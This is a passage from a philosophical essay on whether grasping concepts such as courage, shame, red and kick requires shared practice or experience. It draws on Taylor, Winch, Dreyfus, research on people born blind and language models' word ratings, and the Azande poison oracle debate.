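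Instead of waiting for more cases, the outsider can ask the villagers questions. She could ask about a clerk who contradicts his employer to win a bet. He differs from the clerks they admired only in his aim, so if they don't call him courageous, the aim matters. She could also ask why they admired the clerks and not the gamblers, and they might say that the clerks put something important ahead of their own safety. One such answer can replace dozens of observations. It also helps her see which recorded uses to distrust. For example, an officer who praises his men's courage after they have shot prisoners is flattering them, and a rule for the word would be worse if it matched his use.

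"Something important" is itself an evaluative phrase, so she still has to work out what the villagers would count as important. She can do this without sharing their admiration, by forming a hypothesis about what they care about and testing it against their verdicts. This is a good argument that she needs some idea of the word's point, but not that she needs to adopt the villagers' values.

### How language models apply moral words

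A language model has a much richer record to learn from than this outsider, because its training text contains people's verdicts together with their reasons, including arguments about whether a whistleblower was brave or merely bitter. It can therefore relate "courageous" to other evaluative terms, such as "reckless", "noble" and "worth it". If a model applied "courageous" to new cases as well as people do, that would count against Taylor's claim about new cases, at least if seeing the good in courage means feeling some pull towards it. It would not refute McDowell, because it would not show that courageous acts share a pattern visible without evaluation.

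In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an early attempt to build a machine that makes moral judgements. Researchers trained it on ordinary people's verdicts about everyday situations. Users soon found that small changes in wording could reverse its answers.

Researchers have also built datasets of moral judgements to train and test models. One of these, ETHICS, labels the scenario "I pushed the elderly man in the wheelchair to the ground" as "Unacceptable". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that such datasets mostly contain simplistic scenarios with clear answers, unlike the morally ambiguous questions people bring to language models. Almost any rule about harm gives the right answer about the man in the wheelchair. We can therefore infer little about which rule a model has learned from its success on such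 cases, just as the outsider learned nothing about the accountant from the 90 agreed cases.

A better test would use cases on which plausible rules give different answers, and would compare the model with people. Suppose two villagers, judging separately, agree on 85 of 100 hard cases. A model that agrees with a typical villager on 84 of them does about as well as another villager would. Without the villagers' score for comparison, 84 would look like a failure next to a score of 95 on easy cases.

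Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that current models apply evaluative words consistently. They imagine a student who asks a model instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could provide the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. They argue that a model interprets "helpful" afresh in each context by matching patterns from its training, with no guarantee of consistency.

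In another of their examples, an AI moderator enforces a rule against slurs by banning members of a minority who have reclaimed one as a mark of identity. Someone who understands why the slur hurts people can usually see why it doesn't when the group uses it this way. Edelman and colleagues support their view with such examples, not measurements. They list as open questions how well models keep to values across contexts and whether larger models do this better.

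### Asking people what they attend to

Developers could ask people to state the point of their values instead of relying on a model to infer it. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, recruited to match the national population in age, sex and political affiliation. Following Taylor, they treated values as criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy is a value in this sense, because it is something she wants to honour and not just a condition for getting dinner.

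Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and in the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants said what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and a program running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then interviewed them about their answers.

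If a participant offered a rule or a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the program could ask what good the rule protected, or when the participant had lived by it and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

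The cards can distinguish values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could each be called "honesty". In the first, a person attends to the limits of her evidence, in the second she looks for words her listener will not misread, and in the third she attends to whether what she says feels true to herself. A developer who tells a model to be honest has not specified which of these it should do.

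To learn how the values were related, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about imaginary people who moved from living by one value to living by another, and asked participants whether each person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew a link from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more.

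This ranking gave some weight to experience without anyone naming the experts. Sixty participants who discussed the abortion question mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The evidence is thin, because it concerns one value on one question, and only 22% of the sixty, or about thirteen people, had put that value forward.

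Even so, the result suggests that people may need experience to find a value but not to recognise it. Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants could judge moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". If they could, that counts against the individual version of the participation claim. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers accept that more research is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people.

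They also tested whether the cards carried over to other situations. Participants saw cards from all three questions and chose those that would be wise for their own question. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise, but the figures would look the same if the cards were broad enough to suit almost any conversation. The software had also favoured cards that resembled the participant's own.

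Klingefjord and colleagues make one argument that supports Taylor. They think the cards are hard to fake because only someone who regularly lives by a value becomes familiar with what it requires her to notice. Yet GPT-4, which had not lived by any of these values, drafted cards that participants accepted as their own. The participants may have supplied everything important in the interview, or the model may have already known what people who hold such values look for. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

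A card on courage would help the outsider with her 100 cases a great deal, because it would tell her what the villagers look for and leave her with much less to guess. She would still have to judge whether she had found it, since the card is, in Winch's terms, another formula that somebody has to apply. For example, one criterion from the abortion interviews directs the chatbot to "people in their life with more wisdom and life experience", and a model that follows it must be able to tell who is wise.

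The study does not show whether a model would apply the cards to new cases as the participants would. Of the participants, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, but they were not judging a model's behaviour. The researchers left training a model for later work. They illustrate the idea with a conversation in which GPT-4 selects cards and follows them to advise a parent whose son does not want to take his medication.

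### Thick models of value

All three researchers joined the larger group behind *Full-Stack Alignment*, which turns the approach into a programme. Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", named after thick concepts and anthropologists' "thick descriptions" of what people do. They contrast these models with two common ways of telling a machine what people value.

Developers can represent values as a ranking of preferences, but this may show that a man puts his career before his relationships without showing whether he is ambitious or under pressure from others. They can also use plain text, such as "The AI should be fun", but that sentence does not specify what fun requires or when other things matter more. A thick model would include the reasons for a value and its connections with other values, for example that a woman looks after her health so that she can be there for her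 children. If she told an assistant that she wanted to live healthily, it might ask whether she cared about a long life or about vitality and joy.

Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but does not determine what anyone says. Some of the restrictions they consider concern where values and norms come from. One proposal requires a system not only to contain the content of a norm but also to acquire it in a way that is connected with a practice in which people really follow it. This is close to Winch's view, but it requires only that somebody, not necessarily the system, take part in the practice. They also mention research in which artificial agents identify a community's norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. An observer could do this from outside the community.

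They describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They hope explicit structure will let a system reason reliably about values in unforeseen situations. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, such a structure has a pattern to capture, though the pattern may be too complicated for anyone to write down. If McDowell is right, anyone or anything using the structure must already have some sense of what matters to people, and more structure will not supply it.

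## Shared experience: what feeling, perception and a body contribute

The outsider who studied the villagers' use of "courageous" did not admire what they admired, but she knew what it was like to be afraid and to have something to lose. Without that, she might never have guessed what the clerks were risking. Other concepts seem to depend on experience more directly. A person can learn what a Tuesday is without having any particular feeling, but it is natural to think that someone who has never felt ashamed, seen anything red or kicked a ball does not fully know what "ashamed", "red" or "kick" means.

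### The circle around shame

Taylor argues that any explanation of shame is circular. Shame is what people feel in certain situations, such as being caught in a lie. But some people caught in a lie feel only annoyed, so we have to add that the situation must be shameful or humiliating, and a shameful situation is one that makes people ashamed. Describing what ashamed people do doesn't help either. They hide, but people also hide from armed pursuers. To tell the two kinds of hiding apart, we have to say that ashamed people are covering up their shame.

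Taylor concludes that "we have to be within the circle". He says this takes experience and a language, by which he means both the words people use and the ways they blame, exhort, admire and esteem each other. Most people enter the circle by growing up among others who do these things.

He is probably right that no definition in other terms will teach the concept of shame to someone who has no idea of it. But many concepts that have nothing to do with feeling are also defined in circles. A sale is an exchange for a price, and a price is what a buyer pays in a sale. Physics students learn "force" and "mass" together by working through problems that involve both. The circle shows that a learner has to acquire the concepts of shame, humiliation and this kind of hiding together, but not that she must have felt shame to do so.

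A woman who has never been ashamed of anything might grow up with a brother who often is. She knows that he is ashamed of his accent, although he doesn't think it wrong to have one, so she can tell shame from guilt. She knows that he will leave the room if a guest imitates him, and that telling him nobody noticed will make it worse. She can predict his shame, avoid causing it, and apologise when she fails. She seems to be inside Taylor's circle. However, she has presumably been embarrassed, or worried about what others thought of her, and she may understand her brother by extending those feelings. Someone with no such feelings would be a better test, but a human being like that is hard to find, as with promises.

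Taylor himself allows that reading can help, since a powerful novel may give him the picture of an emotion he had not been aware of. He thinks a richer vocabulary of emotion also makes people's emotional lives richer, and he sees no neat line between identifying emotions better and becoming able to feel them differently. Someone might, for example, take her irritation with a successful friend for disapproval of the friend's job. Once she recognises it as envy, the feeling changes, since she may now be ashamed of it. Taylor therefore describes people as self-interpreting animals, an idea he connects with the German philosophers Wilhelm Dilthey and Martin Heidegger in his 1977 essay *Self-Interpreting Animals*.

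On this account, people's emotions and their words for emotions develop together. A language model can learn from its training text how humiliation, blushing and hiding are related, but if it feels nothing, a richer vocabulary will not give it a richer emotional life. Taylor's account is about people, so, like Winch's, it would need further argument to cover other kinds of learner.

### Dreyfus's argument from the body

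The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the bolder claim that machines without bodies would fail even at everyday tasks. He argued this in the article *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent* (1967) and at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He starts from Descartes, who thought that a machine could always be told apart from a person because each of its parts serves one particular action, while reason can deal with any situation. Dreyfus answers that a modern computer has so many possible states that this objection no longer proves much. He suspects that what computers lack is a body that moves itself and is involved in what it does, rather than an immaterial soul.

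Dreyfus's argument begins with perception. A note in a melody sounds as it does because of its place in the melody, so people cannot recognise the tune by first identifying each note separately. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. People looking at the front of a house see it as having a back and an inside, although they may have no definite idea what is there. Dreyfus concludes that we perceive details in light of a partly indeterminate expectation about the whole. He thinks a digital computer cannot have such expectations because it must take in each piece of information explicitly or not at all, and so has to build the whole out of the details. He attributes the expectations to the body, both as a system of nerves and muscles and as our power to move and handle things. In his view, a programmed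 robot would lack them even if it had wheels and mechanical arms.

Dreyfus's most striking example was speech. People hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. Machines of the time could reliably distinguish only 20 to 100 sound patterns. Dreyfus wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that would type what people said to it, and that further progress was unlikely, but ordinary phones now transcribe speech.

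Dreyfus was right that listeners use meaning to identify sounds, but wrong that only a being with a body could do it. Engineers built systems that learn from huge numbers of recordings which words tend to go together, and use that knowledge to identify unclear sounds. Language models do something similar with text. They represent "bank" by different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan, because the surrounding words alter the representation. Each number is determinate, as Dreyfus said it would have to be, yet the whole sentence still affects how each word is represented. In fairness, he was attacking programs that applied explicit rules to separately defined features, and the engineers who succeeded largely gave up that approach.

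Dreyfus also claimed that understanding depends on bodily needs and actions, and the success of dictation software does not refute this. He says that a man who reaches for water and gets milk by mistake at first tastes neither, and is completely disoriented. The man recovers quickly because he is having a meal, which limits what the liquid might be. On this view, the glass and the milk mean something to him because he gets thirsty, reaches and swallows. A machine could describe the episode perfectly without doing any of this. But Dreyfus had supported his view largely by pointing to things machines could not do, so he lost much of his evidence when they learned to do them.

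A defender can correctly reply that dictation software learned from the speech of people with bodies, but this supports only the community version of the claim.

### What people born blind know about colour

One way to test the individual version is to study people who lack one kind of experience but share the rest of human life. Aristotle claimed that thinking is impossible without mental images, and according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of research on the body's role in thought, sighted people often have a similar intuition. If this were correct, colour words might mean very little to people blind from birth.

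Blind people know a good deal about colour. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of work on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can draw causal inferences about colour. For example, a blind person might reason that two ripe bananas will be the same colour because of how bananas grow, but that two cars of the same model may not be, because buyers choose the paint. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people's understanding of colour is more similar for natural kinds, such as bananas, and for objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than for other manufactured objects.

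The differences between blind and sighted people appear when researchers ask for finer detail, or don't mention colour at all. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes two earlier experiments. Connolly and colleagues asked blind people to name the colours of fruits and vegetables, and most did so accurately. But the blind participants did not use colour when sorting fruits and vegetables into groups. Kim and colleagues, from the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group, compared how blind and sighted people categorised animals by colour, size, height, shape and texture. The answers were similar overall. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

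This last difference may come more from what people talk about than from sight. People often say that elephants are big, but they seldom compare bears with cows. The sighted participants may also have been wrong, since a dairy cow outweighs most bears. These studies measure how closely blind people agree with sighted people, which doesn't always reflect how much they know.

People can form even odd associations with colour without sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Apparently people can learn the association through language, but seeing seems to strengthen it. Similarly, people with red-green colour blindness connect colours with emotions much as others do, whether they are shown colour words or coloured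 patches, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. This is weaker evidence, because they can still see other colours.

*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared brain activity in blind and sighted people as they judged the meanings of words such as "flash" and "sparkle", and found no especially large differences between the groups anywhere in the cortex. In sighted people, the words did not raise activity in the early visual areas above its resting level. The researchers infer that people represent even "sparkle" in abstract networks that blindness leaves intact. The result may not hold for colour, because some earlier studies found that visual areas responded to colour words in sighted people but not in blind people.

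This evidence counts against the idea that having a concept requires the particular experience it is about, but it does not show that anyone could understand colour without any experience at all. Blind people take part in human life. They feel the sun, choose clothes, and live among sighted people who talk to them and correct them, which is why Harry Collins could use imitation games with blind people to study how much someone can learn from talk.

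### How language models rate words

Language models come closer to that case. Psychologists have asked large groups of people to rate thousands of words for how pleasant each word is, how easy it is to picture, or how strongly they experience it through each sense or part of the body. For *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini for similar ratings of about 4,442 words. Of the 18 scales they used, seven did not mention any particular sense or movement, six concerned the senses, and five concerned movements of parts of the body.

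The models kept replying that they had no body and so could not experience a word through it. The researchers therefore asked how far "human beings" experience each word. This tested what the models knew about human experience, and a blind person could try to answer the same kind of question about colour.

Xu and colleagues compared models with people using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Suppose people rank four words by how much they involve the legs, in the order run, kick, sit, hope, and a model swaps the first two. Two words are then each one place out, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)), or 0.8.

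For pleasantness, GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-4 scored 0.93. GPT-4 scored 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 for vision and 0.38 for the feet and legs, while GPT-4 scored 0.76 and 0.58. GPT-4's median score was 0.77 on the scales that name no sense or movement and 0.57 on the others.

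People do not agree perfectly with each other either, so the researchers also compared single runs of a model with single people. On all seven general scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales, they found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with a person less than another person would. The other three models fell short on every sensory and movement scale.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If images made the difference, the gains should be greatest on the scales most closely connected with vision. Xu and colleagues measured this connection by correlating human ratings on each scale with ratings for vision. Words that people experience strongly through sight also tend to be easy to picture (a correlation of 0.69), but they are no more likely to involve taste (0.01). The strength of the connection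 accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

The pattern fits their explanation, but the companies have not published how else these models differ, so something other than images may have caused it. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, which makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's success to images.

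Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including some released in 2026. They changed the earlier study's design, using 751 nouns and 14 different scales, and asking how strongly the rater relates each word to colour, emotion, movement and so on. The table shows the correlations with human ratings for some of the models.

| Model | Senses | Own movement | Emotion, morality and thought |
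|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall average, 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues give two estimates of the agreement between two groups of people, about 0.89 and 0.78, so it is either somewhat below people or about level with them.

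The newest large models rate sensory content well and do not seem to need images to do so. Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, scored 0.81 on the senses, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model that also takes images, scored 0.30. Training on images was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score on this test.

Movement is still a weakness, though scores vary widely. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, scored 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12. Neither has a body, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps partly the wording of the question. When Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a separate set of human ratings about grasping, the correlation was 0.88, well above its 0.66 for the hands and arms. They suggest that models do badly on movement either because writers seldom describe it or because it depends more on bodily experience. The large differences among models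 without bodies make the second explanation less convincing, at least for these scores.

### What comes to mind unasked

Rating questions specify what the model should consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also repeated a study in which people read abstract nouns and listed four properties, situations or associations for each. For "justice", someone might write "relief", "a courtroom" or "law". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and verbal associations. For each of 293 nouns, they checked whether a model's answers were divided among the categories in the same way as people's.

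The best model's answers had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, while the researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Their answers were much more similar to each other's than to people's, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words, gave a similar result.

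The comparison is a little harsh on the models. Two whole groups of people would reach a correlation of 0.97, but a single person would fall well short of it. In the original version of the first study, people responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap, since the models differed from people in the same direction in the second experiment, which involved no translation.

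Similarly, the blind participants who could name the colours of vegetables did not use that knowledge unprompted when sorting. Nobody would conclude that they didn't know what a tomato was, so the models' lists are weak evidence that the models lack the concept of justice. The gap may still matter in practice, because people rarely say which considerations are relevant. For example, a model asked by a manager to draft a dismissal letter could ignore how humiliating dismissal is, even if it would rate dismissal as humiliating when asked. Chlapanis and colleagues did not test whether models behave this way.

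### Emotion concepts inside the models

Researchers can also look for emotion concepts in a model's internal activity. Chlapanis and colleagues did this with two of Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool represents the activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers removed the final noun from sentences and recorded which features were active when the model was about to supply it. They then checked whether the same features correlated with human ratings of other words. For most scales, the best feature's correlation with the ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8.

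Next they fixed certain features at a high value while one of the models listed properties of abstract nouns. Raising the feature for inner states increased answers about inner states and emotions by 9.4%, and raising the social feature increased social answers by 14.7%. The features therefore influence what the model writes. However, some also respond to words outside their category, and the researchers regard this part of their work as exploratory. They cite a 2026 paper by Sofroniew and colleagues, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which identified similar internal patterns for emotions in Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

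These findings make it harder to say that models only repeat emotional phrases. To continue a story about a humiliated man, a model has to keep track of his humiliation even in sentences that do not mention it, and the experiments suggest that it has internal patterns for doing this. But keeping track of shame is different from being ashamed, and a novelist can track a character's shame without feeling it herself.

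### Red, kick and shame

The most obvious limit on how people born blind can use the concept of red is that they cannot look at a shirt and say that it is red. A model that accepts photographs can identify a red shirt in one, though few people would say that it therefore knows what red looks like. So it may be possible to recognise a colour without having experienced it.

Frank Jackson, who defended the argument from learning with Pettit and Smith, published a better-known thought experiment in 1982. In it, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees red for the first time. Some critics reply that she gains only the ability to recognise and imagine the colour. On either view, she could already have answered every factual question about traffic lights and paint.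 Those answers would not show whether she had the concept of red, because that depends on whether we count what she gains on leaving as part of the concept.

Missing experience ought to matter more for "kick", because much of what a footballer knows is in how she moves. But rating tests measure only which words people connect with their legs, so a model that matched people's ratings perfectly would still lack the skill of kicking a ball. A spectator who has never played may lack it too, but she understands what the players are doing, as the illiterate man understands what his scribe is doing.

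The main difficulty with shame is understanding why it moves people, rather than recognising or doing. The models' ratings are close to people's for pleasantness and fairly close for emotion, and the woman with the ashamed brother knows when he will be ashamed and what he will do. She could even predict that he would walk home in the rain rather than accept a lift from the people who laughed at his accent. But, like the newcomer who predicted every verdict about sophistication, she might still not understand why anyone would prefer that.

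## Understanding another way of life by comparing it with one's own

A woman who has never felt shame can still compare her brother's reactions with her own embarrassment. Similarly, anthropologists studying a society they did not grow up in can look in their own lives for something that corresponds to what they see. The best-known argument about how well this works concerns the Azande of central Africa, who tested whether someone was bewitching them by giving poison to chickens.

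### The poison oracle

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard published his study *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937. The Azande believed that some of their neighbours were witches, who had inherited a bodily substance that let them harm others without performing any rite. They saw witchcraft as an ordinary nuisance that came up almost daily, although Evans-Pritchard noted that "Most of their talk is common-sense talk".

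The Azande believed in natural causes as well as witchcraft. When a granary collapsed, they could see that termites had eaten its supports. They used witchcraft to explain why such events hurt people, not how they happened. Evans-Pritchard, in *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of the same book, describes these beliefs as a natural philosophy of misfortune, which also gave people a set way of reacting to misfortune and values to live by. But he opens the chapter by saying that witches, as the Azande conceive them, "clearly cannot exist".

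The Azande consulted oracles, above all the poison oracle, to find out who was responsible for a misfortune. They gave a fowl a substance called *benge* while someone asked a yes-or-no question, having decided beforehand which answer the fowl's death would mean. They then gave *benge* to a second fowl and reversed the meaning of its death. In one example, a man asks whether Prince Ndoruma has put bad medicine in the roof of his hut, and the fowl dies, which means yes. He then asks whether the oracle told the truth, with survival now meaning yes, and the second fowl survives. The answers agree only because one fowl died and the other lived, so a batch of *benge* that killed every fowl would have given contradictory answers.

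The oracle sometimes gave contradictory answers, or later events seemed to prove it wrong. The Azande might then say that the *benge* was bad, that the operator had broken a ritual taboo, that witchcraft had interfered with the oracle, or that the question had no straight answer. Many of the oracle's answers were never tested. If it indicated that witchcraft made a man's journey dangerous, he stayed at home, and nobody found out what would have happened if he had gone.

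The Zande belief that witchcraft is inherited raised a different difficulty. When a suspected witch died, his family could have his intestines searched for witchcraft-substance, in the hope of clearing the family's name. Because a Zande clan consists of people related through the male line, Evans-Pritchard reasoned that if one man turns out to be a witch, everyone in his clan must be one. By the same reasoning, if no substance is found in another man from that clan, the clan contains no witches. After enough post-mortems, this reasoning would imply both that everyone is a witch and that no one is.

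The Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. A man whose dead relative had the substance might say that the relative was illegitimate, which cleared the man but did not remove the general contradiction. Evans-Pritchard thought this was because the Azande had no theoretical interest in the matter, and because the situations in which they spoke of witchcraft never forced them to face it.

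### Whether the oracle was failed science

Evans-Pritchard did not think Europeans were more intelligent than the people he studied. He admitted that he knew little about how rain forms, and that he believed it had natural causes because everyone in his own society did. People elsewhere had picked up their belief in rain magic in the same way. He thought magical reasoning could be logical. If witchcraft causes illness, it makes sense to ask an oracle which witch is to blame. But he held that only scientific ideas agree with objective reality.

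Winch's 1964 essay *Understanding a Primitive Society* accepts most of Evans-Pritchard's description but rejects this last step. Winch agrees that people's beliefs must be checked against something independent of what they happen to think, and warns that giving up this requirement leads to extreme relativism. But he denies that science provides the only such check. In the Bible, God rebukes Job for losing sight of God's reality, which is not a mistake that an experiment could correct. Even in science, an experiment has a result only for people who know the methods.

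Some readers overlook the first half of this position. Overing's *Introduction*, which recounts the debate that followed, summarises Winch as arguing that our sense of reality is a social construction. Winch made the more careful claim that what counts as agreeing with reality differs from one use of language to another.

Winch therefore asked how the Azande used the oracle's answers. They used them to decide what to do, rather than treating them as hypotheses or collecting them out of curiosity. Without the oracle, they felt as lost as an engineer who had to build a bridge without calculations. Winch thought that a European who pressed them towards a contradiction they would never have reached by themselves had misunderstood them.

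Winch compares the contradiction with a game that Wittgenstein imagined, in which whoever starts can always win by a simple trick. People can play until someone points out the trick, which ruins the game because they can no longer try to win as they did before. The Azande, however, carried on as before when they learned of the argument about clans. Winch takes this as a sign that their beliefs about witchcraft were not a theory of the world, since a contradiction would have ruined a theory.

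French (2011) offers another possible explanation in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, arguing that Zande beliefs about witchcraft do resemble the theories of Western science, and that scientific reasoning also contains inconsistencies. If he is right, the Azande could have had a theory and still reasonably left the contradiction alone.

Winch's account also fits some questions to the oracle better than others. The man who suspected Ndoruma wanted to know what to do, but that depended on whether the prince had put something in his roof. This was a question of fact, which a search of the roof might have settled. People can use an answer to guide their actions, as Winch says, and the answer can still be false.

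### Harvests, prayers and a lost soul

Winch was also replying to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that we can understand a belief and still judge it to be irrational or incoherent. In a passage that Winch quotes, MacIntyre discusses Zande rites meant to secure the welfare of the community. The Azande believed that these rites worked unless somebody present had evil thoughts. A disaster after a proper rite with no evil thoughts would refute this belief, but nobody could ever rule out evil thoughts, so the belief was never refuted. MacIntyre thought it could be rational only among people who had no science or technology to learn from about what makes a method effective. He accepted that this meant judging the Azande by scientific standards.

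Winch answers that the Azande did have technology. They took every practical measure they could to make their crops grow, and distinguished these measures from magic. He therefore thinks they probably did not expect a rite to affect the crops as practical measures did. English speakers also use causal words in different ways. What made John get married, for example, is not the kind of thing that makes an aeroplane crash.

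Winch suggests comparing Zande rites with prayer. On his account, a Christian who prays for something and adds "Thy will be done" is recognising that she can't control the outcome, rather than using a technique to get what she wants. This recognition helps her go on living if she is disappointed. A harvest rite may similarly express an attitude to what people can't control. He adds that Zande ideas of witchcraft gave people ways of dealing with resentment, revenge and atonement, so that neighbours could go on living together after a misfortune.

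MacIntyre's other example, which seems harder to make sense of, is that some Aboriginal Australians reportedly carried a stick or stone that they treated as their soul. A man who lost his would anoint himself as people anoint the dead. MacIntyre says that it is easy to give the rules for using this concept of a soul, but that the concept makes no sense. Winch replies by imagining a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair. When he loses it, he feels guilty and asks her to forgive him, as if his carelessness had been a betrayal. Husbands and wives may feel much the same about a lost wedding ring. Winch suggests that the man with the stick is expressing a concern for his life as a whole, including its end.

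The comparison makes the practice less baffling, but it is a guess based on a few sentences. The lover knows the hair is only a keepsake. If the other man believes his soul is literally inside the stick, MacIntyre's objection still applies. An anthropologist could try to find out how literally he means it by asking, for example, whether someone who stole the stick would have his soul.

Winch thought practices could be irrational, but his examples depend on other practices. A black mass gets what sense it has from the real Mass, and he thinks astrology is related to astronomy in a similar way, so critics can judge such practices by standards from the same culture. In *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a reply to Winch's essay of the same title, H. O. Mounce objects that, on this view, a practice could be irrational only if it was a perversion of another one. According to Kevin Cahill, the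 philosopher Cora Diamond thinks Winch had no good reason to assume that a real conflict between two systems of thought is unintelligible, because the conflict itself can create the terms in which the two sides disagree.

European courts in Africa gave many occasions for such conflicts. A Zande might tell a colonial judge that the oracle had proved his neighbour guilty, and the judge might refuse to consider the oracle as evidence. They would have different ideas of proof, but they would also disagree about whether the neighbour did it. This supports Diamond's view and counts against a version of Winch's on which each side could be right only in its own terms.

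### Extending one's own way of life

Winch's proposal holds up better against these objections than his defence of the oracle does. He thought that Europeans had no category like the Zande category of magic, and that if they insisted on sorting it into science or non-science, they would learn only that it is not science. He proposed that they instead make room for it by relating it to things they already understand, which would also change how they see those things. A 1999 chapter on Winch, *Seriously to study another way of life*, takes its title from his statement that to do so is "necessarily to seek to extend our own".

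In *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, Sharrock argues that Winch never meant to offer a method for understanding other cultures, and that the misunderstandings Winch discusses come from philosophical preconceptions in one's own culture. One such preconception would be the idea that a harvest rite must be either a technique or a mistake.

Like Taylor, who relied on someone else's book about the Japanese village, Winch relied on Evans-Pritchard's book about the Azande. Evans-Pritchard had lived among the Azande and found it hard during his fieldwork to free himself from their way of thinking, yet Winch arguably saw something in their rites that Evans-Pritchard had missed. Comparison therefore seems able to replace at least some participation in the other way of life. But Winch was comparing the Azande with people who pray, marry and mourn, and he had lived among such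 people all his life.

### Birth, death and sexual relations

At the end of his essay, Winch proposes three "limiting notions" from which an anthropologist can begin comparing two societies: birth, death and sexual relations. He takes them from the eighteenth-century Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who observed that every nation he knew of had some religion, solemn marriages and burials. Winch thinks that customs vary enormously but that birth, death and sex are central to every society, so someone puzzled by foreign institutions should look at how those institutions relate to these three.

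He calls them limiting because they help determine what we mean by a human life. Animals just live, but people also have some idea of what their lives are for. I think of an animal's death as an event that I may watch and outlive. My own death is the end of my world, and of my capacity to do good or evil, rather than an event in my life, so my attitude to life is also an attitude to death.

My birth isn't an event I have lived through either, but it places me in relations with particular people, to whom I have obligations I never chose. As for sex, Winch says that a man lives a man's life and a woman lives a woman's, and that being one or the other is a way of experiencing the world rather than one experience among others. *The Good and Bad in Sexual Relations* (2020) points out that sexual relations, unlike birth and death, necessarily involve encounters with other people, whether real,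 imagined or only desired.

Winch thinks the three notions also limit what we could recognise as a morality. He finds it incoherent to suppose that a society could have the same feelings of approval and disapproval about the length of people's hair that we have about sexual conduct. Cutting a man's hair is a serious matter in the story of Samson, but only because it is connected with other things, including sexual relations.

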